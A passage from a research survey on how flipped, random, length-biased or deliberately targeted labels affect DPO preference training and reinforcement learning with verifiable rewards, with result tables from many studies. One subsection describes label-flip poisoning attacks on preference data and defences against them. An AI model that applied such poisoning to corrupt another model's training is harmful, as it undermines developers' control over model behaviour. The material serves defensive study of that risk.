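Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a length bias. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with labels flipped either at random or according to response length. The length-based flips taught the model to prefer shorter answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response.

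| Method | Type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

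For plain DPO, flipping 10% of labels based on length reduced accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. As length-based flips increased from 10% to 40%, accuracy changed little and in no steady direction, so those changes may be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between length-based and random flips is much larger.

Dr. DPO did better than DPO at every rate of random flips. With 20% or more of the labels flipped by length, it did worse than DPO and fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Dr. DPO favours pairs that the model already fits, which is risky once the model has learned the length rule.

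GAPO, which Cho, Kim and Kim propose, slightly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose own margins fall furthest. This weighting detects errors only weakly. With 20% random flips, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth. GAPO held up best against moderate length bias, but at 40% it did no better than plain DPO.

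The experiment may also make length bias easier to notice than it would be in practice. The added bias favours short answers, but the chosen responses in common preference datasets tend to be longer, so a model that learned this bias would lose accuracy on the test pairs. Annotators who favour long answers would presumably do so in the test set as well. A model that learned their preference could then score higher on held-out pairs, and DPO does tend to lengthen a model's responses.

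### Targeted flips

Someone who deliberately corrupts a dataset can choose the labels that matter most. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested defences against such attacks by flipping 30% of 160,000 training labels. They call that rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured the outcome as the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained with DPO on clean labels, where 0 means no difference.

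When the flips affected the pairs with the greatest potential influence on training, plain DPO ended at 0.155. Removing the most influential pairs before training reduced this to 0.018, and giving them less weight reduced it to 0.064. This test suits the defence unusually well, because the defence removed the same kind of pairs that the attack had changed. The benefit was much smaller when the flips were chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. Removing influential pairs then lowered the divergence by 9% compared with DPO with the same extra regularisation, and down-weighting them lowered it by 5%.

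With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it also discards or weakens correct labels. The main experiments used simple log-linear models on fixed text embeddings, so they provide little evidence about how much the attack would change a large language model, or whether users would notice.

### Errors that leave the order intact

Some datasets record how much better one response is than the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2 ratings that run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns a set of thresholds along with the rewards. A reward gap between two responses that falls beyond the outer thresholds predicts a rating of 3 or −3, and a gap near zero predicts a tie.

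They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings, either by replacing a rating with a random value from the whole scale or by moving it one step up or down. The scores below are averages on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two tests of whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score.

| Ratings corrupted | RewardBench, one-step shift | RewardBench, random rating | RM-Bench, one-step shift | RM-Bench, random rating |
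|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

Shifting every rating by one step did almost no damage. The shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference, but can't reverse it. Accuracy on the corrupted training ratings fell while accuracy on clean validation ratings stayed nearly constant, so the reward model evidently did not memorise the individual errors.

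Afsharrad and colleagues call these shifts systematic, but each rating was equally likely to move up or down, so the shifts cancel out on average, unlike a habit of favouring long answers. If every annotator exaggerated by one step, the learned thresholds could probably move to compensate, since the order would still be intact, but the experiment did not test this. A constant bias towards the first response would be more serious because it would turn some ties into false preferences.

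Random ratings also do less harm than reversing the same percentage of preferences would, because a random value on a seven-point scale reverses a preference only three times in seven and produces a tie one time in seven. Replacing 25% of the ratings reverses about 11% of preferences, and replacing 75% reverses about 32%. When half the ratings were random, the score on RewardBench's safety questions fell only slightly from its clean level, from 89.7 to 87.8, while the score on its harder chat questions fell from 72.8 to 63.6. This fits the averaging explanation if safety preferences are clearer and more alike across examples.

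### What cleaning real datasets gained

If real labels contain many harmful errors, removing them should produce better models. Yeh and Li (2025) tested this in *Clean First, Align Later* with PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B with SFT and DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the models' responses with a separate reward model.

The most successful method checked every label against six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them disagreed with the label. The table shows average reward for this method and some alternatives. The last column is rDPO, the variant of DPO that corrects for random flips.

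| Dataset | DPO, no cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip | Unanimous vote, remove | rDPO, no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 4.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 3.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 4.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.81 |

Cleaning the data raised the average reward in only 22 of 52 cases, across 13 methods and four datasets. Majority-vote removal was the only method that raised it on every dataset. Removing pairs succeeded in 19 of 32 cases, but reversing suspect labels in only 3 of 20.

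To see why flipping labels did so badly, Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Reversing the label on such a pair doesn't help, because neither response is much better than the other. People seem to have trouble with these pairs too, since Ghafouri and colleagues' annotator gave the same greeting three different scores.

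GPT-4o's verdicts look more favourable to cleaning. For nearly every method, it rated the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data in more than half of comparisons. But ties count as successes in this measure, so two equally good models would also score above 50%. Filtering UltraFeedback by reward gap gave a success rate of 68% even though it lowered the average reward from 4.11 to 3.89.

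Yeh and Li say that removing 20 to 30% of the data works best, which is close to the estimated noise in Anthropic's data. Their results support this only loosely, since the average reward peaked at 10% in four of the eight comparisons where they varied the share from 10 to 40%. Chance may account for some of the variation. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs selected by unanimous vote roughly halved the reward, but removing those selected by majority vote, which included all of the same pairs and more, raised it.

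Majority-vote removal worked well with seven other training methods, improving average reward in 26 of 28 combinations of method and dataset. It was less reliable with four other starting models, where it helped in 11 of 16 cases. The reward model used for scoring was not among the six that voted, but it may score responses similarly, in which case part of the gain reflects training on pairs that match reward models' preferences.

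Without cleaning, rDPO scored below plain DPO on all four datasets. rDPO assumes that errors are random and occur at a known rate, which probably isn't true of real labels, although different tuning might have narrowed the gap. Majority-vote removal also improved rDPO on every dataset, so cleaning still helped even when the loss was corrected for random flips.

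## Experiments with weak, reversed and random training signals

Cleaning a real dataset changes thousands of pairs at once, so it reveals little about what makes a single pair useful. Other researchers have deliberately trained on data that lack something apparently essential, such as a good chosen response, the correct ranking of the two responses, or any connection between the training signal and response quality.

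In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public chatbot arena. In the remaining pairs, the chosen response was still better than the rejected one, but both came from models weaker than the two Llama models that the researchers trained. They used either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the chosen responses alone, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

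| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the larger model to imitate the weak responses lowered its score by 7.8 points, while training it to prefer them to even weaker ones raised its score by 0.6. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair the delta. Under their delta learning hypothesis, this difference can be enough to improve a model that already writes better than either response.

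The comparison with SFT can't establish this by itself. DPO keeps the model close to its reference model, so it might do less damage than SFT, and a gain of 0.6 points could come from further training in general. Geng and colleagues therefore ran controls that changed only the order of the responses or the gap between them.

### Reversed and equal pairs

The first controlled experiment used the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count, in place of quality. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

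| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained with DPO to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in its training data had more than three. It had learned to prefer more headings, with no indication of where to stop. A small but consistent difference within pairs can therefore have an extreme effect on what the model writes, which is worrying if the difference is an annotator's habit and not a real improvement. SFT on examples with nine headings also produced more headings than the examples had, so its imitation isn't entirely literal.

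The last two rows are the controls. If DPO on text with headings made a model write more headings regardless of the labels, the equal pairs should have raised the count, but they barely did. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1.

Geng and colleagues then applied the same test to general quality. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer the same 50,000 prompts. They then trained the larger model with DPO, using its own answers as the chosen responses and the smaller model's as the rejected ones, so no chosen response was better than what the larger model could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2.

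The reversed run is the strongest evidence against a generic benefit of training, because it used the same prompts, texts and algorithm. If training had a general effect g in both runs and an effect d that changed sign with the order of the pairs, then g + d = 0.4 and g − d = −0.7, so g = −0.15 and d = 0.55. On these figures, all of the gain came from the order. But both effects are small, and a different random seed could shift averages by a few tenths of a point. The heading experiment therefore gives the clearer result, even though its task is artificial.

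### Matching a recipe that used much stronger models

The gains were larger when Geng and colleagues applied the idea to the complete training recipe of Tülu 3, a family of open language models. Tülu 3's developers had used strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to build the preference data, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller one write every rejected response, and used no judge. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

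| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B is weak on average here, but not at every skill. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the SFT model only 31.2, so the rise to 42.6 after DPO doesn't show that a model can surpass its teachers. IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, gives better evidence, because the SFT model already scored higher than Qwen 2.5 3B (71.3 against 64.0) and DPO raised its score further, to 78.6.

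The labels in this experiment were also noisy, since a smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. When GPT-4o judged the Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule, so changing about a fifth of the labels hardly affected the overall result. Most of the disputed pairs were probably close calls, and GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Scores on individual skills changed more, with GPT-4o's labels raising TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowering MATH by two points.

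Geng and colleagues tested how good the chosen responses have to be by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and having GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the SFT model, improved performance less than the rating gap predicted. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the SFT model, stronger ones added little, although other researchers consider chosen-response quality more important.

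Two of the 21 datasets made the model being trained worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering both is harmful when even the rejected response is better than what the model being trained would write, because training then discourages good answers.

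### Why two wrong teachers can give a right difference

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its correct label is 1 if θ\*·x is positive and 0 otherwise, where θ\* is the true direction. A model is another direction, θ, and the share of inputs it misclassifies is its angle from θ\* divided by 180°, so a model at 36° is 80% accurate.

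A student model learns from two teachers. For every input, the more accurate teacher supplies the chosen label y_c and the less accurate one the rejected label y_r. The update is proportional to

(y_c − y_r) · x

which is zero whenever the teachers agree. The student learns only from disagreements, and with two possible labels, one of the teachers must then be right. Suppose that the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and make independent mistakes. The better teacher alone is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of inputs, and the worse one alone on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Of the pairs that have any effect, 39% have the wrong label. This is ordinary preference data with a high flip rate, and the correct labels win on average. The better teacher doesn't have to beat the student. It only has to be right more often than the other teacher when they disagree.

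Over many inputs, the average update points along θ_c − θ_r, the difference between the two teachers' directions (scaled to length 1). Write α_c, α_r and α₀ for the cosines of the angles that the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student make with θ\*. The component of the update along θ\* is α_c − α_r, which is positive if the chosen teacher is more accurate. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors, and these do harm if they reinforce the student's own. Training starts to help when

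(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. Geng and colleagues show that, for a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help the student once the dimension d is above 2,000.

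The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In this example, if all three models' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along θ_c − θ_r and its accuracy falls to 57%, below both teachers. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel in the difference, and the student can reach about 87%, provided its own errors are still unrelated to theirs. Models from the same family probably share many mistakes, which may partly explain why pairing a model with a smaller one from its family works. But classification with two labels is a more favourable case than text generation, where two responses can both be wrong in different ways.

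### Where the contrast carries the wrong information

A larger and a smaller model also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how such differences turn into systematic noise. If the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r, then someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

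1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%, regardless of the number of pairs. The feature may also predict the label much better on one kind of prompt than overall.

One experiment took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, for which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with new ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. The original data raised the SFT model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points from 38.75. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Across the trained models, the chosen response's implicit reward exceeded the rejected one's about 27% more often with single-pair data, even though the benchmark gains were smaller. The models fit the pairs well by learning something other than response quality.

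Length could explain the results for the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the larger model's response was longer more than 80% of the time, but not for the OLMo pairs, where it was longer slightly less than half the time. Formatting was still a strong clue to which OLMo response was the chosen one. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and hash signs scored the chosen response above the rejected one 83% of the time, and did so every time for another pair of models.

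If style was the problem, mixing responses from more models should reduce its effect. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and used benchmark scores to decide which of two models supplied the chosen response. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. A third model improved by less, and Mistral 7B did not improve. All four remained well below their results with the judge's labels.

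This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu 3 result, where data from a single pair of Qwen models worked as well as data made with a judge and many strong models. Curci and colleagues used different generators and trained mostly smaller models, several of which had already been through preference training, but their experiments don't show which difference mattered. Deltas can also fail for other reasons. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on pairs from a 7- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered its score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The final answers could rank only 18 to 24% of pairs in that study's data, mostly because both responses were wrong.

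### Random and incorrect rewards in RLVR

A parallel dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a different training method that raises the same question about wrong signals. Here the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer. A match usually earns a reward of 1 and anything else 0. Under the most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the size and direction of the update depend on the advantage of each response:

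advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers match, those 4 each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other 12 each have −0.58. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before training.

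| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's tendency to write Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it. Those solutions were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to about 96%. Without any training, making the model begin by stating that it would use Python raised its score by about 15 points, to 64.4%. The same opening made Llama and OLMo models perform worse, and incorrect or random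 rewards rarely improved them.

That prompt is an important baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that nobody should credit reinforcement learning with better reasoning unless it at least beats what better prompting achieves without any training. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction even though the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping in GRPO, which means that changing a token's probability stops improving the training objective beyond a certain limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2 times the old value. The upper limit is 0.012 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but 1.08 for one with a probability of 0.9, which can never reach it. This asymmetry favours what the model already tends to do. When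 they removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared and results varied by chance from run to run. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a rival account. As Mao, Yu and colleagues summarise it in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

### Many of the "incorrect" answers were correct

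The result for incorrect answers has a simpler problem, which is that some of those answers were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong reference answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases the checking program had not matched the same answer written in a different form.

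They then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly incorrect reference answers using a program and a language model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose reference answers were wrong. After training on these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded any boxed answer. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between training on correct and incorrect answers was only 5 points.

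Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid, which goes somewhat too far. Even with every reference answer wrong, their model beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a problem. It did worse than the untrained model when both had several attempts, which suggests that training had made it more consistent without extending what it could solve. They also report that training on "random annotations" left the model worse than before training. Each problem received a random whole number as its reference answer, so rewards depended on matching that number rather than on a coin toss. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match, its advantage is 3.87, and training strongly reinforces a meaningless answer.

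As the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 100%, the drop in performance grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points. Several algorithms designed to cope with noise did no better than plain GRPO when half the answers were wrong. Real mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five starting models, training on the original version gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

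### Noise tolerance depends on the starting model and the task

Qwen's unusual response to bad rewards could mean that it had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark questions in the model's earlier training data. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, add evidence from inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, while the full text of problem and answer became less so. This divergence did not appear on a newer benchmark free of leaked questions. Accuracy on that benchmark rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the increase came from better formatting.

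Memorisation isn't the whole explanation, however. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks with and without signs of leakage. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, but it never did so for a set of puzzles about newly defined arithmetic operations. Random rewards still helped with those puzzles, as the table of accuracies shows.

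| Model and task | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, operations | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, operations | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logic | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 | 19.2 |

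They conclude that bad rewards help only where the model can already solve the task if given enough attempts. Correct rewards helped everywhere in the table, and always by more than bad ones. But the rule has exceptions, since incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on a set of counterfactual questions that the models were good at.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced varying shares of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most combinations of model and task did about as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even at 70%, but at 50% and above, Llama models got worse on those subjects and Qwen models got worse on unfamiliar graph problems. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of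 wrong answers. Llama seemed to be fitting the answers without learning how to reach them, and its written reasoning often didn't support its final answer.

The evidence so far is a correlation between model families that differ in many ways. Rahman and colleagues went further by changing the starting model. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then applied SFT on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning. The new version improved under RLVR with 70% wrong answers, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version did not. The same SFT without the extra text wasn't enough at this noise level, so mathematical knowledge and step-by-step reasoning both seem to matter.

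Mao and colleagues isolated the role of the starting model even more tightly by comparing two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2 7B. One came from the end of its main pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which uses more selective data. They trained both on the same stored responses to arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards, in 16 matched runs.

| Source of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
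|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Since the data were identical, the better outcomes for the later checkpoint must come from the checkpoint itself. The runs were also more uneven than the averages suggest. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, so the other fifteen runs barely improved on average. The result in the last row depends less on a single run, because the average gain would still be about 12 points without the best one. Random rewards can therefore improve some models, but they are not a reliable way to train them.

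The results also depend on the prompts. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a problem step by step. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, but without the instruction no run exceeded 23%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and broad sets of prompts. With random rewards, training on mathematics alone could reinforce answers that the model already tended to get right, but training on a broad mixture made the model's output more random and its abilities worse.

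### What carries over to preference pairs

Noise percentages measure different things in preference optimisation and RLVR. A flipped preference label always pushes the model the wrong way, but a wrong reference answer in RLVR has no effect unless the model produces that answer. Even then, training penalises the correct answer only along with every other answer that doesn't match the reference. Making every reference answer wrong is therefore much milder than flipping every preference label. *Reasoning or Memorization?* defines a closer equivalent to flipping every label, an inverted reward that gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one.

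Flipping 50% of preference labels makes them random, so it is comparable to training with random rewards. At that flip rate, Gao and colleagues' DPO models lost to the SFT model more often than they won, whereas Qwen2.5-Math improved by 21 points with random rewards. DPO has no clipping step, so if clipping explains Qwen's gain, DPO should not produce a similar gain from random preference labels. DPO also usually trains on stored responses, often from other models, and these may not contain the habits that random rewards amplify in a model's own output.

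The starting model probably matters in preference optimisation as it does in RLVR. Im and Li found that the Llama models that best separated two kinds of statement before training also tolerated the most flipped labels. This fits the RLVR results, though Im and Li tested far fewer models. Zhu and Kang's audit is also relevant, because showing that a method tolerates wrong labels requires checking that the labels are wrong.

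In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. They built four datasets, covering every combination of correct and incorrect final answers in the chosen and rejected positions. The larger model's average score on mathematics was about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training with correct answers chosen over incorrect ones gave the best result, but training with incorrect answers chosen over correct ones also improved the model slightly.

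That looks like the generic benefit that Geng and colleagues' reversed controls seemed to rule out. Lee and colleagues argue that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This could explain why pairs with equally correct answers helped. It explains the reversed pairs less well, since solutions that end in a wrong answer presumably contain worse reasoning on average. It seems more likely that DPO had some general effect on this model's mathematics, perhaps on how it lays out a solution. Lee and colleagues trained only one starting model in these experiments, and given the RLVR results, a Llama or OLMo model might respond differently to the same reversed pairs.

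## What changes in the model during training

Most of the experiments so far compare a finished model with the one it started from. Researchers have also tested DPO models at intervals during training and examined what changes inside the network. Their results are relevant to two of the candidate explanations from the first section: that developers stop training before the model memorises individual errors, and that fine-tuning changes only a few broad features of the model's behaviour.

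### DPO leaves most rankings as they were

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In a five-epoch run with Pythia, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. But when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when validation loss was rising.

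A model at that stage is a long way from DPO's theoretical optimum. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the optimal model satisfies

log(π\*(y_c|x)/π\*(y_r|x)) = log(π_ref(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α))

In the worked pair from the first section, the reference model favours the rejected response by 4 in log-probability. With β = 0.1 and 80% of people preferring the chosen response, the last term is 13.9, so the optimal model would favour the chosen response by 9.9. Chen and colleagues did this calculation for the four released models whose ranking accuracies were 40 to 42%. With perfect optimisation, their median accuracies over a range of β values would have been 93 to 99%.

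A model that keeps most of its original rankings can't have memorised many labels, if memorising a label means becoming more likely to write the recorded winner than the recorded loser. When the reference model ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap, a flipped label will seldom reverse that ranking. But a correct label will just as seldom reverse a wrong ranking with an equally wide gap, so some of the apparent resistance to wrong labels may be resistance to labels in general.

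### Length changes first

A model's answers can change quickly even if few of its rankings do. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on the same dialogue data, in which chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the DPO model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, also peaked then. Over the rest of the two epochs, the answers kept getting longer and the KL divergence kept growing, but the win rate didn't improve.

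Training on preference pairs whose responses differed in length by 5% nearly doubled the length of the model's output. Geng and colleagues saw the same kind of exaggeration in their heading experiment.

Held-out pairs would barely have revealed the problem. Park and colleagues calculated the implicit reward of the dataset's own responses and found little or no link with length. For responses the trained model wrote, however, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. The model had learned something about length that showed up mainly outside the range of its training data, where its own responses fall.

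A modified DPO loss adds α(length of chosen − length of rejected) to the reward margin. With α = 0.1, if the chosen response is ten tokens longer, the margin starts at 1 instead of 0 and the pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If it is ten tokens shorter, the initial weight is 0.73. With this loss, response length grew little at first and the win rate rose throughout both epochs. The final model had a higher win rate than the standard DPO model. Its KL divergence was less than 40% of the standard model's, and its answers were almost half as long.

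So the early peak under standard DPO doesn't mean that the model had learned all it could from the data. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for long answers and then failed to learn subtler features. The experiment covers one dataset and one size of model, but it shows a weakness in any argument that relies on short training. Stopping early preserves whatever the model learns first, which may be an easy feature such as length, whether or not it makes answers better. If the annotators' errors favour long answers, the model could learn that bias in a short run and miss much of the rest.

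### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's log-probability in the worked pair from −42 to −45 and the rejected one's from −38 to −50. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 12) = 0.9, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.341. The margin is larger than the 0.3 in the original example, and the loss is therefore lower, even though the model is now about 20 times less likely to write the chosen response than before training.

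Probabilities add up to one, so the lost probability must go to other responses. The pair contains no information about whether those responses are good. Any improvement depends on how the model generalises from the two responses in the pair to all the others it might write.

*3D-Properties* traces displacement to the slopes of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities. The slope for the rejected response is π(y_c|x)/π(y_r|x) times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. Once the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability. Training then mainly lowers that probability, and the chosen response's probability tends to fall with it if the two responses share many words and patterns.

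A toy experiment in the same paper shows the sequence. A three-layer network chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts, and the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 12%. At first the chosen responses gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later the chosen responses lose probability too, while the two responses that never appear in the training pairs gain it.

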